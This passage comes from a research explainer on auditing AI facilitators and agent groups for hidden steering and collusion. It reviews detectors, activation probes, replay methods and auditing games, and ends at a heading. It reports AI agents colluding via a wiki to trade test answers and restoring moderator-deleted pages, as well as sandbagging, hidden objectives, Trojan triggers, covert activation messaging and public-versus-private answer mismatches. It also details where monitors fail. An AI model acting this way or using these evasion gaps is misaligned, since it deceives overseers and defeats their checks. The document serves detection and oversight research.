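The text, link and timing detectors each worked only while the campaign left the trace they were built to detect. An operator with a language model can reword posts, stagger them and drop links with almost no effort. The meaning detector was harder to evade. It turns each post, in English or Russian, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so translation didn't hide the campaigns. It found every campaign that pushed its story four times a day.

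The detector failed against the quiet campaigns despite its 94% score. That score means about 6% of the real channels, or roughly 12, ranked above a typical campaign channel, which is enough to fill the top ten. To catch eight of the ten channels in the hardest campaign, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real channels, or about 32, so only one flag in five would be correct.

Those false alarms were uneven across groups of channels. The detector flagged 30% of the "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. During the war, the wording detector instead flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. Only eight channels were Israeli, so these rates are rough. Still, channels that relay the same sources resemble one another, and a detector can easily misclassify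 them as a campaign.

The success in detecting loud campaigns may come partly from how the invented channels were made. The same language model also wrote their ordinary posts, using the same day's headlines, so the channels probably resembled one another even without the story posts. The story posts clearly mattered too, because the scores fell when there were fewer of them. Testing the ordinary posts alone would show how much of the similarity came from using the same model.

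The researchers' other experiment suggests it could be a lot. They built a simulated version of Telegram in which the model Qwen2.5-72B played 100 ordinary channels and reacted to real posts from 20 official and state-run channels. All five detectors failed in this simulation. The meaning detector scored 61% in one run and 58% in another on a paraphrased campaign of the type it had ranked perfectly in the real data. To catch 80% of the campaign channels across the simulated tests, it flagged 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels.

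The campaign channels were harder to find partly because they published about four times as many ordinary posts as before, but mainly because the simulated ordinary channels already looked as if they were coordinated. With no campaign present, their median coordination score was 6.1, compared with 0.14 for their real counterparts.

In some runs, ordinary channels could read the campaign's posts, and some began repeating the story. When the campaign was paraphrased, 15 ordinary channels repeated it in each run. The meaning detector flagged 11 of those 15, compared with about half of the other ordinary channels. So people persuaded by a campaign can look like its members.

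### Coordination without a coordinator

The channels in *TeleTwin* followed a fixed plan, but Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn of more flexible coordination in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Varied posting rhythms would help a swarm evade timing detectors.

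Their article, published in *Science* in January 2026, is mostly a forecast. Many real campaigns are still crude. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found coordinated accounts that relied on copied text and concentrated retweeting, so the older detectors remain worth running.

Schroeder and colleagues recommend testing detectors against simulated swarms, but the *TeleTwin* results show that such tests can give misleading results unless the simulated bystanders are as varied as real people.

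Agents can coordinate without a leader. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network with 40 ordinary agents and 10 that promoted a political candidate and a hashtag. The 10 campaigners knew only their goal in one setup, also knew who their teammates were in a second, and also held regular votes on strategy in a third.

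| | Goal only | Knew teammates | Voted on strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in which posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Orlando and colleagues emphasize that knowing one's teammates produced nearly as much coordination as voting. For an auditor, the "goal only" column matters more, because these campaigners had made no agreement and didn't know who their teammates were, yet their posts were already almost as similar as those of agents who planned together. Similar posts therefore mostly indicated a shared aim. The comparison with ordinary agents also exaggerates the contrast, because half of the ordinary agents supported the campaign's views and half opposed them.

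*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents can carry out coordinated influence together while each one's behaviour looks normal. The researchers placed 80 coordinated agents among 200 simulated people. Opposition to capitalism rose by 33 percentage points, but opposition to feminism rose by only 0.5. In a 50-round discussion about abortion, the agents left after round 30, and part of the shift remained. An auditor who read only the end of that discussion would have seen none of the agents responsible. Because the people were simulated, the results are weak evidence of how far real people's opinions would shift.

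### The wiki incident

In September 2026, the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that AI agents had been using a small German wiki as a message board. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents spent about two months on the site, a largely dormant programming wiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) says thousands of agents used it to trade answers to a timed test, and volunteers have since found more such sites.

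Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, used the wiki's public logs to test statistically for coordination. Agents working together might edit the same page close together in time more often than chance would predict. Murtuza counted the pairs of edits that different agents made to the same page within a set time, then compared that count with the counts after shuffling the agents' names.

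The first analysis found significant coordination, but it had a serious flaw because it excluded pairs of edits by the same agent before running the test. Suppose a page has four edits, two by agent X and one each by Y and Z. They form six pairs, and dropping the X–X pair leaves five, so the observed count of pairs by different agents is five out of five. Shuffling the names among the edits usually gives both edits in one of those five pairs to X, which lowers the count to four, and no shuffle can raise it above five.

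With thousands of edits, nearly every shuffle gives a count below the observed one. Murtuza's first analysis found that 2,286,667 of 2,286,667 pairs involved different agents, with a p-value of 0.0005, the lowest possible with 2,000 shuffles. Almost any data would have given this result, even edits by agents that had no contact with one another. Murtuza noticed the mistake only because the two counts were identical.

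The corrected test listed the pairs without using the agents' names. It also left out a few pages that nearly every visitor edited, such as the front page, because including them would have raised the number of pairs about twentyfold. In 24,052 of the 27,162 remaining pairs, or 89%, the two edits came from different agents. This high share is not evidence of cooperation, because chance would have produced a higher one. If the 606 agents had all written equally often, assigning names at random would have given about 99.8%. Some agents wrote much more than others, which lowers the chance figure, but the observed count was still significantly below the counts from shuffled names, so agents tended to follow their own edits with more of their own.

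Yet the posts show agents passing information to one another. Murtuza found the language of relaying, such as round numbers, timers and urgent requests for status, in 4,320 of 13,692 edits. An earlier search for general words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33, because the agents used other words. The figure of 4,320 is approximate, since a keyword can't show whether anyone used the information. But 53 agents also restored pages that the wiki's moderator had deleted.

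Both results can be true because they measure different things. If an agent posted its answers in several edits and a hundred others read them without editing, the test would count the edits and miss the readers. Murtuza also notes that the test has little power to detect moderate coordination among so many agents. Failing to find coordination with one statistic therefore doesn't show that a group's members are acting independently, especially if they say in their messages that they are cooperating.

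An auditor can guard against Murtuza's original mistake by shuffling the names in the raw data and then running the whole analysis, including every filter. If the auditor repeats this many times, a sound test at the 5% level should detect coordination in about 5% of the shuffled sets, while the faulty version would have detected it in nearly all of them.

### Looking for collusion in a meeting

A secret agreement among Mara, Omar and Ruth could leave joint patterns, such as all three supporting one another or citing the same unusual fact. A facilitator steering alone leaves no such patterns, because it doesn't need anyone else's behaviour to match its own. If these methods find no joint patterns, the auditor therefore gains no evidence about whether the facilitator was fair.

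A single meeting also contains far less data than a social network. Five reviewers can form ten different trios, so if the auditor shuffles their names, any given trio will come out as the most mutually supportive about one time in ten. Even the strongest possible result from one meeting is therefore weak evidence. If the same five people sit on three more panels and the same trio comes out on top every time, this would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 cases.

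Unfortunately, three honest people with similar values would produce the same pattern. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, point out that observers usually can't verify intent directly, and recommend accumulating evidence instead of relying on one indicator. For the grants panel, several comparisons would help:

- **Earlier opinions.** If all three ranked A first in their written reviews, their support in the meeting is no surprise. If Mara and Omar ranked B first but defended A from the opening minute, before anyone had offered a new argument, the auditor should ask why. Agreement in the reviews doesn't clear them, however, because they could have colluded before writing them.
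- **Rare details.** Suppose Mara and Omar both wrote that the pilot covered 400 patients, when the application says 40. They probably share a source. Two reviewers who both mention the partner hospitals may simply have read the application.
- **Divided roles.** Colluders may each help A in a different way, and a detector based on similar text will then miss them. The auditor can instead label which project each message helps, and check whether the three take turns answering objections to A more often than A's supporters do in comparable panels.
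- **Order.** Someone whom Ruth has just persuaded will start repeating Ruth's points. The auditor's record of who made each claim first can reveal this if it also notes when the others changed their positions.

Agreement is most suspicious when it recurs across panels and the reviewers' earlier opinions don't predict it. Even then, the reviewers may be friends who defer to one another without any secret plan. The auditor should also check whether the method flags some kinds of reviewers more than others. Two nurses may look coordinated because their training leads them to use the same terms and raise the same concerns, much as the Telegram channels did because they relayed the same sources.

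Agents that run on the same model may seem coordinated even when they have no hidden agreement, as the ordinary channels in the simulated Telegram did. The auditor should therefore compare a group of agents with other groups that have the same models and visible instructions but no shared hidden goal.

The agents on the wiki also communicated outside the channels their developers had intended. An auditor therefore needs the meeting transcript and logs of every file, website and tool the agents could write to. Auditors may also be able to detect collusion from the models' internal activity. They will rarely have comparable records for human reviewers, and a private phone call before the meeting would leave no trace in the chat.

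## Replaying discussions, asking participants privately and inspecting models

An auditor who reads only the transcript can't tell whether the facilitator invited Ruth to speak last because she was quiet or because she supported A. Intervening can help answer such questions and can also reveal effects that leave no trace in the chat, such as a reviewer changing her mind without saying so.

To replay a discussion, auditors need the meeting's records and a copy of the facilitator that they can run. To question participants privately, auditors need a way to reach them during the meeting, and to question the facilitator, they need a way to send it their own messages. Inspecting a model's internal activity requires the most access, because the software company must either hand over the model or take the measurements itself.

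### Replaying a meeting

A replay has four steps:

1. Save everything the participants saw up to a chosen point, including the applications, the instructions and the opening round.
2. Change one element, such as the facilitator, a summary or the speaking order.
3. Run the rest of the discussion many times with the change and many times without it.
4. Compare the results.

Suppose five agents play the reviewers. A wins 34 of 50 runs with the company's facilitator and 22 of 50 when the same model has neutral instructions. Chance would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 2% of the time. But all the runs replay one meeting, so they can't show whether the facilitator favours its operator elsewhere. To test that, the auditor has to replay many different panels and treat each as one observation.

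In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) used replay to test how much the chair of a medical meeting affects its decisions. Seven agents played a spine surgery department and discussed 20 published cases of a compressed spinal cord in the neck. The researchers generated the case reports and risk assessments once and reused them word for word. They changed only the prompts of the chair, who made the decision, and of the chair's deputy. Four versions of the chair (consultative, autocratic, avoidant and one with no set persona) each handled every case three times.

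| | No persona | Consultative | Autocratic | Avoidant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to operate now | 57% | 52% | 93% | 2% |
| Intended surgery, now or later | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Cases where all three runs agreed | 50% | 40% | 85% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 25% | 25% | 81% | 86% |

The autocratic and avoidant personas pushed the decision in opposite directions, although they mainly changed when to operate and not whether to.

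The agreement figures could easily mislead an auditor. Some clinical systems treat agreement between runs as a sign of reliability, and by that standard the two most biased chairs were the most reliable. But a chair that chooses to operate in 56 of 60 runs will usually agree with itself whatever the patient's condition. If it picked at random at that rate, three runs would all end in "operate now" about 81% of the time.

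One patient, a 75-year-old man, had signs of both a compressed spinal cord and excess fluid in the brain. The chair without a persona reached three different conclusions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose the same operation every time and never mentioned the fluid. The real patient had that operation, continued to get worse, and later needed treatment for the fluid. A facilitator whose panels choose A in every replay may likewise be consistent only because it is biased.

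Some of these effects are unsurprising, because the autocratic prompt told the chair to decide quickly and reject certain objections. The deputy's prompt changed too, so the study can't fully separate the two agents' influence. A second version is more informative for auditors because it described only the chair's personality, such as self-esteem that depends on being right, and didn't mention treatment or tests. The autocratic chair still chose to operate now in 77.5% of runs, compared with 15% for the avoidant chair.

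The company's instructions to the facilitator could therefore bias a panel without mentioning A. For example, a facilitator described as impatient might favour whichever project the panel discusses first. An auditor who finds no stated preference in the instructions should still replay the meeting with different instructions.

A badly designed replay can hide a bias. Before each decision, a program gave the chair a list of the most important medical warnings, and every version of the chair acted on at least 76% of them. But across all the warnings, including minor ones that appeared only in the transcript, the autocratic chair left 72% unaddressed and the chair without a persona left 50%. Similarly, an auditor who gives the facilitator a list of objections before asking for a recap may not notice that the facilitator usually leaves some out.

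### Starting from a shared first round

A saved first round also records what everyone thought before the facilitator intervened. In *Leadership as Coordination Control*, Kwak (2026) had agents answer questions independently, then started discussions from those same answers under three styles of leadership. One leader demanded revisions until answers met a standard. Another set a shared goal and told the agents to explore different approaches. The third switched between exploring and converging, depending on how much the agents disagreed. Only two of the 36 combinations of style, model and task type were more accurate than a simple majority vote on the first answers.

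Accuracy doesn't reflect changes that cancel out, so Kwak also measured recovery and breakage. Recovery is the share of wrong first majorities that end in a correct answer, and breakage is the share of correct first majorities that end in a wrong one. If a leader fixes ten decisions out of 100 and spoils ten others, accuracy stays the same although 20 outcomes have changed. An auditor can also count how many panels move towards the option the operator prefers and how many move away from it.

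Kwak also tested a leader that took the same kinds of action but followed an arbitrary rule. It corrected wrong majorities no better than voting did. For the grants panel, the equivalent control would be a facilitator that picks topics and speakers at random. This would show how much opinions move under any facilitator that intervenes this often.

### Comparing agents with their own reading of the evidence

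Another baseline is what each agent concludes from the evidence alone. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, used this baseline to trace how influence passes from agent to agent. Their 32 cases came from campaigns to recall elected officials in Taiwan in 2025. Three agents in turn judged whether voters should recall an official, and each passed its view and reasons to the next. All three read the same official evidence, but the first also read ten real social-media comments, most in favour of recall.

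The comments moved the first agent by 0.171 on a scale from −1 (against recall) to +1 (for recall), which is about half a step on the seven-point scale it used to answer. The second and third agents never saw the comments, but their views shifted too, by 0.105 and 0.078.

Most of this influence passed through the written reasons. Later agents ended up 0.021 above their evidence-only views when agents passed on only their verdict and confidence, and 0.097 above when they also passed on their reasons. But only 4.9% of the first agent's reasons restated a claim from the comments, and its view shifted by 0.147 even when its reasons restated none. An auditor who searched for restated claims would have missed nearly all of the influence.

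The gap between an agent's final view and its evidence-only view also includes ordinary influence from other agents, so the researchers ran matching chains without the comments and compared the two gaps:

effect = (view with comments − evidence-only view) − (view without comments − evidence-only view)

The evidence-only view cancels out, leaving the difference between the two replays. This changed one conclusion. The order of the models in the chain seemed to matter when results were compared with evidence-only views, but not when they were compared with matched chains without the comments.

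### Why people are harder to replay

Agents can start each replay with no memory of the last one. Five human reviewers who met again under a new facilitator would remember the objections and how they had voted, so researchers who study people have to compare different groups or give one group several different tasks, as in the charity experiment.

An auditor could have agents play Mara, Nils and the others, but those agents may behave differently from the real reviewers. They may be too alike, as the simulated Telegram channels were, or reproduce only part of a personality. Bai and colleagues described their autocratic chair as tending to stop weighing evidence once it had formed a view. Given only this description, the chair decided quickly but ignored no more warnings than a chair without a persona. A simulated reviewer described as stubborn might likewise respond to objections that a stubborn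 person would ignore.

An auditor can avoid this problem by replaying only the AI facilitator. The auditor keeps the real human messages up to the recap and has the facilitator write the recap 100 times. The auditor then changes one fact, for example by editing the applications so that the company's partner is behind B instead of A, and has the facilitator write another 100 recaps. If 60 of the first 100 recaps omit the smartphone objection but only 25 of the second 100 do, the partnership probably explains much of the omission.

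This shows what the facilitator does, but not whether it changed anyone's vote. It also requires the model version and settings that the facilitator used in the meeting. If the edit makes no difference, the auditor has ruled out only one cause, because the model may still prefer apps, whoever is behind them.

### Asking participants privately

A private probe is a question that one participant answers outside the discussion, without the others seeing the answer. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) used private probes to compare what agents say in the discussion with what they answer privately. In each run, ten agents discussed one factual question for 16 rounds. Zero, one or three of the agents were adversaries that kept arguing for the same false answer.

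After every round, the researchers asked each of the other agents the question in a separate call. A language-model judge labelled these private answers. It also labelled whether each public message endorsed, rejected, hedged on or ignored the false claim. The study covered six models and 143 questions, chosen so that models almost never gave the false answer before the discussion.

Without an adversary, 0.6% of the ordinary agents finished with the false answer. One adversary raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. With three adversaries, ordinary agents held the false answer privately in 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. When they held it privately, they endorsed it publicly about a third of the time and otherwise mostly ignored the claim or hedged.

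In one discussion, the question was where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born. The correct answer is Amsterdam, and the adversaries said Orchies. An agent called Grace privately answered "Orchies" before and after the second round, but in its public message it only asked about the discrepancy. A reader of the chat would not have known that its answer had changed.

Huang and colleagues tested several other explanations:

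- **Timing.** Agents might have changed their answers only after speaking. But in 87.7% of the turns that ended with a false private answer, the agent had already given it before the round.
- **Summarizing.** Agents might merely have been reporting what the group had said. When the researchers asked for the agents' own views, 86.4% of the false answers stayed the same.
- **Labelling errors.** Adjusting for the labels of a second judge model lowered the final figure for three adversaries only from 60.5% to 57.8%.

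Larger groups offered little protection against a single adversary, which misled 45.6% of agents in one-to-one conversations and 39.3% of agents in groups of ten on the same questions. The difference was not statistically significant. Agents that still held the true answer rejected the false claim publicly in only 61.9% of their turns.

It is less clear that the agents "believed" the false answer. The researchers didn't change the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Each private answer came from a prompt that included the last five rounds of chat, and without that chat the agents would presumably have given their original answers. Still, the private answers suggest how these agents would have voted at that moment, which is what someone auditing a decision needs to know.

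A more serious limitation for auditors is that the adversaries stated their claim openly and repeatedly, so anyone reading the chat could have identified them. The study shows that influence can have hidden effects, but it didn't test hidden steering. Private answers alone may not show who is responsible, because ordinary agents helped spread the falsehood. An agent's chance of adopting it in a given round rose from 9% when no other ordinary agent held it to 66% when at least five did.

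### When agents agree only in public

The opposite mismatch also occurs. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah et al., 2026) had pairs of agents discuss a promotion, a political bill or the submission of a research paper. At each turn, an agent gave a public reply and an "off-the-record" reply that its partner would never see.

Without added pressure, the agent under study took different sides in its two replies about 3% of the time. When it could lose something by disagreeing, such as its partner's future support, the average across ten models rose to about 40%. Individual results ranged from 0% to 92%, depending on the model and whether the pressure came from past favours or future ones. No prompt told the agent to agree. In some cases, it said off the record that it had agreed because of career risk or an obligation to a sponsor.

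Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues don't treat the off-the-record replies as the agent's true beliefs. Both replies are outputs, and the researchers changed only the audience. For an auditor, the two studies together mean public statements may overstate or understate how far opinions have moved.

Private probes are more useful when the auditor repeats them during a meeting. In the earlier example of a 9-point shift towards the operator's favourite, the auditor could also have asked reviewers for their first choice three times during the meeting. The table shows the hypothetical share who chose the favourite.

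| When asked | Suspected facilitator | Other facilitator |
|---|---|---|
| Before the meeting | 30% | 31% |
| After the opening | 34% | 34% |
| After the objections | 32% | 32% |
| After the recap | 42% | 34% |
| At the vote | 44% | 36% |

Almost all of the 9-point shift occurs at the recap, so that is the message to examine and replay.

When the participants are agents, the auditor can copy the conversation, question the copy and then delete it, so the question can't affect the meeting. Human participants remember being questioned, so reviewers who rank the projects five times may stick to their early choices or become suspicious. The auditor can check for this by privately questioning reviewers in a random half of the meetings and comparing the final votes with those in the other half.

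### Questioning the suspect

An auditor can ask the facilitator whether it favours A, but the answer is weak evidence. A facilitator with a hidden goal may lie, and one with an unintended bias may honestly but wrongly deny it. The auditor can learn more by creating situations in which the bias should show.

In *The Adaptive Interrogator*, Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of search for "Trojan" agents, which behave normally until something in a conversation triggers them. A judge agent questions the group, and an evolutionary algorithm improves the questions by keeping those that work best, varying them and trying again. The method only requires exchanging messages with the agents, so it works on models whose internals are secret. It detected up to 100% of Trojans in some configurations and rarely flagged harmless groups.

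The 100% figure is a best case, and finding a biased facilitator is probably harder. The company's facilitator might favour a project only when the application names one of the company's partners. An auditor who watches real meetings might wait years for enough such applications, whereas one who questions the facilitator can invent 200 in a day. But the triggered behaviour may be only a slightly warmer recap, which an auditor can't detect from a single reply.

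Testing hundreds of possible triggers also produces false leads, so the auditor should retest the most promising ones on new panels. Those panels should look real, because a facilitator that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. This method probably exposes an instruction in the prompt more easily than a preference acquired in training, since the facilitator may repeat or paraphrase the instruction.

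### Reading a model's internal activity

As a model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier trained to recognize a pattern in them, such as one that appears when an agent is colluding. It is unrelated to private probes, which are questions.

Researchers usually measure such detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which the Telegram tests also used. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen guilty case above a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

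*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) introduced NARCBench, a set of tests for detecting collusion. In its main scenarios, four agents on a committee choose between two options. In half of the runs, two of the agents have secret instructions to push the worse option and a private channel for planning. An activation probe scores each agent, and a simple rule combines the scores, for example by taking the highest score or by subtracting the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest.

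AUROC reached 1.00 on the committee scenarios for all four models tested. It was also close to 1 on a blackjack task in which the agents passed signals in ordinary table talk. Other new tasks, such as sabotaging code or slanting news, were harder. With one model, the best method caught only 38% of the collusion at a false positive rate of 1%. If 1% of cases involved collusion, about 28% of its flags would be correct.

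Rose and colleagues also tried the method on agents that nobody had told to collude. These agents sometimes approved each other's work even though a software bug prevented them from checking it properly. The AUROC of the five methods ranged from 0.49 to 0.73. The researchers say that further analysis is needed to tell whether the agents colluded or simply judged badly.

Some agents pass activations directly to one another, so part of their communication never appears as text. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for these hidden messages and tested it in simulated auctions where some bidders secretly agreed to bid low. The monitor learns what normal messages look like and flags unusual ones. It then compares the receiver's bids with those in a matched run, ideally one that blocks the message, so it relies partly on replay.

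The average AUROC was 0.993 when both agents came from the same model family and 0.854 when they came from different ones. At 0.854, an innocent case scores as more suspicious than a guilty one about one time in seven. The conditions favoured detection, because the attack used a fixed code and the researchers told the receiving agent to expect a private message. The guilty cases also included collusion in ordinary text, so the figures don't measure detection of hidden messages alone.

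### Why a biased facilitator may look different

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) found that activation probes mostly detect an instruction to collude, not an agent's decision to follow it. Earlier tests had compared agents that received such an instruction with agents that didn't. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received it and refused. A probe trained by the NARCBench method couldn't tell the refusers from the colluders (AUROC 0.46).

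A probe trained with refusers among its innocent examples separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model was reading.

They also showed why detectors should make their judgment before the vote. After it, a rule that flagged any vote for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 using only the result. Before the vote, the transcript often contained little evidence, since in 57% of attempts no colluder had publicly argued for the target. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best detector based on public positions caught 5% of attempts and the best activation probe caught 86%, though much of the probe's advantage came from detecting the instruction.

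These findings matter for the grants panel because every AI facilitator, even a fair one, has private instructions. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt another published detector, which flagged 88% of colluders but also 76% of agents privately told to coordinate honestly, so it might flag almost any facilitator. An activation probe could instead miss a facilitator with an unintended bias, which has neither an instruction to favour A nor a decision to do so for the probe to detect.

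A facilitator also works alone, and lone colluders were the hardest to detect in Mohsin and Rahman's tests. It does a different job from the reviewers, so a rule that compares agents within a meeting may flag it because of its role. To avoid this, the auditor would need to compare it with other facilitators running on the same model.

Activation probes may be more useful when a bias comes from training. In a further test, the researchers trained some agents to push the colluders' option, so no prompt had to mention it. The best activation probe still distinguished them from honestly trained agents, with an AUROC of 0.995. But at the alarm threshold set on earlier data, it also flagged 21% of the groups with honestly trained agents and 28% of those with untrained ones. Another activation probe, trained on agents' own choices to join or refuse, gave no false alarms in this test but caught only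 14% of the groups with biased agents. An auditor would need to reset the threshold using facilitators known to be fair.

The software company may refuse access to the model's activations, and human participants have no activations to read. A company willing to share activations could also share the facilitator's prompt, which is much easier to inspect. The auditor should therefore read the prompt first, then replay meetings with a neutral prompt. If A's advantage remains, the model itself may be biased, and an activation probe is worth trying. None of these studies tested such a probe on a facilitator.

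## Designing a red-team/blue-team study of steering

Researchers have mostly tested the detectors described so far on easier targets than the grants panel's facilitator, such as openly manipulative answers or agents told to collude. No published study appears to have tested whether auditors who don't know which facilitators are steering can detect steering done through the agenda, summaries and speaking turns. A researcher could test this by having a red team steer some discussions and a blue team try to identify them. Studies of related problems show how to set up such a test and how it can mislead.

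### Earlier auditing games

In an auditing game, one team hides something and another tries to find out what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of four teams found it. The game included no models without a hidden objective, so it couldn't show how often teams would report one that wasn't there.

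*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added innocent models. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. Two of the five models in the main game underperformed unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three performed normally, but two of them had odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, which might tempt the blue team into a false accusation. After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified only one of the five correctly. It accused all three innocent models, and the one model it was confident about deploying was a sandbagger. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two out of five right. Five models are too few to estimate a success rate, since two correct out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

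*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI investigator with different tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The investigator found the behaviour in 36% of attempts using ordinary chat and in 58% with the best additional tool. One tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced success to 22%, so more access doesn't always help. These rates are generous because an attempt counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses was right. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, because every model had a hidden behaviour.

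*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest model for a steering study. One researcher completed ten AI safety projects honestly, then sabotaged new attempts at nine of them to reach a wrong conclusion, producing 12 sabotaged records. A neutral "gray team" chose the questions and enforced the rules. The 25 auditors did 104 audits, each with 90 minutes of working time, AI assistance and permission to rerun experiments.

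The human auditors' suspicion scores had an AUROC of 0.59 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.77), where 0.5 is chance. The auditors fully identified the method of sabotage in only 17% of opportunities. Claude Fable 5.1, working alone and without running experiments, reached an AUROC of 0.73 and fully identified 32% of the methods, but the sample was too small to show that it outperformed the auditors.

### A hidden persuader in a group

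Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, studied 18 pairs of people who held video discussions with a voice agent called Lisa. In one task, the pairs planned a school course on global citizenship. The researchers designed Lisa to nudge each pair subtly towards a preferred outcome, but didn't tell participants about the preference. Lisa sat at the virtual table, waited at the edge for an invitation, or spoke to each person in a private breakout room.

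Participants often challenged Lisa together when it was in the shared space. In the private rooms, they didn't notice its influence because it affirmed their ideas while adding its own. One pair had agreed that the course should offer cultural experiences, but both returned from their private rooms focused on trade, which suited Lisa's preference for teaching about an interconnected world.

The study shows how hidden influence can enter a conversation, but it can't show how much Lisa changed the decisions, because it had no version without a preference for comparison. It also had no blinded auditors.

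*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an insider changed the outcomes of agent debates. Three honest agents and one insider discussed multiple-choice questions, and the insider argued for a wrong answer. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 69% to 25%. A language-model monitor read each finished debate and could name one agent as the adversary or say that all were honest. It identified the insider in 13% of debates.

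The monitor also accused somebody in 20.5% of debates with no insider, which makes that 13% even less useful. If 1% of debates had an insider, fewer than one in 100 of its accusations would be correct.

The insider's messages also differed from a subtle facilitator's. In one debate about adding 1, 2, 3 and 4, the insider said the total was 12, and a neutral agent abandoned the correct answer of 10. A fact-checker could have caught that message without reading the rest of the debate.

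### Assigning goals and styles

A steering study can reuse the grants panel. In each meeting, five reviewers divide a budget among three projects. Each project has one of three invented partner companies, X, Y and Z, and the researchers shuffle the companies among the projects for every meeting. That way, a facilitator that happens to like phone apps, or always takes the projects in alphabetical order, won't systematically help one company.

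Each facilitator is an AI system with its own instructions or training and runs 50 meetings. The researchers randomly assign each facilitator to one of three conditions.

| Condition | Private instruction | What reviewers know | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret goal | Help one company's projects | Nothing about the goal | Gives the blue team something to find |
| No goal | An equally long, harmless instruction | Nothing about the instruction | Provides the baseline and measures false alarms |
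| Declared goal | Help one company's projects | The facilitator announces its goal | Shows how much the influence depends on secrecy |

The no-goal facilitators need a private instruction, such as ending each project's discussion with a question, because some activation probes react to any private instruction. The researchers also pick a company at random for each no-goal facilitator, without telling the facilitator, so that they can compare the chosen companies' budget shares across conditions.

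The declared-goal condition is worth including because disclosure can greatly reduce influence. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked an agent with a harmful hidden goal for advice. On a 100-point scale, their beliefs moved 15.3 points towards that goal in an ordinary chat, but only 3.3 points when the interface exposed the agent's tactics. That interface explained individual replies, so a single announcement at the start of a meeting may reduce influence less.

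Reviewers will probably mention the announcement in the chat, so the declared-goal meetings can serve as practice cases but don't belong in the blue team's test. Taylor and colleagues held a trial game first, which let them check that no information was leaking between the teams.

Honest facilitators should vary as much as steering ones. Suppose 70% of the secret-goal facilitators are assertive, compared with 30% of the no-goal ones. A blue team could flag every assertive facilitator and catch 70% of the secret-goal ones without understanding how they steer. The researchers should therefore use the same mix of styles in each condition, such as brisk, talkative, reserved and challenging. Some honest facilitators should also have odd habits, such as always inviting the quietest reviewer to speak last.

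Several people should write the secret instructions. Shenoy and colleagues warn that their 12 sabotaged records all came from one researcher and don't represent sabotage in general. The source of the goal should also vary, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents describing a behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. A study that used only one method might make detection look too easy or too hard.

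### Checking the messages

Before the blue team starts, the gray team should confirm that each steered message looks harmless on its own. Otherwise the study would test whether the blue team can spot manipulative wording in single messages. Separate raters see the messages one at a time in random order, without the surrounding chat, and judge whether each is manipulative or unfair.

Suppose raters judge 20 messages from each of 62 secret-goal and 100 no-goal facilitators, and flag 9% of the first group's messages and 8% of the second's. If the correlation between messages from the same facilitator is 0.05, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +4 percentage points. The two groups' messages count as similar enough if the researchers decided in advance to accept a difference of up to 5 points. A statistically insignificant difference isn't enough to show this, because a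 small sample could easily miss a large difference.

Careless or inconsistent raters could also make the two groups look alike. In the DISARM project, two researchers labelled 100 of the agent's replies and agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.35 to 0.49 depending on the label. The gray team should therefore mix in some openly pushy messages and check that the raters flag them.

A pilot is the best time to find out that a red team is too obvious. The DISARM researchers piloted their agent on 12 people, who often recognized its intent without help from the interface, so the researchers made it subtler for the main study. A red team that fails the message check in a pilot can rewrite its instructions, but if it fails in the main study, the researchers should report the failure rather than quietly drop the worst facilitators.

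### Checking the outcomes

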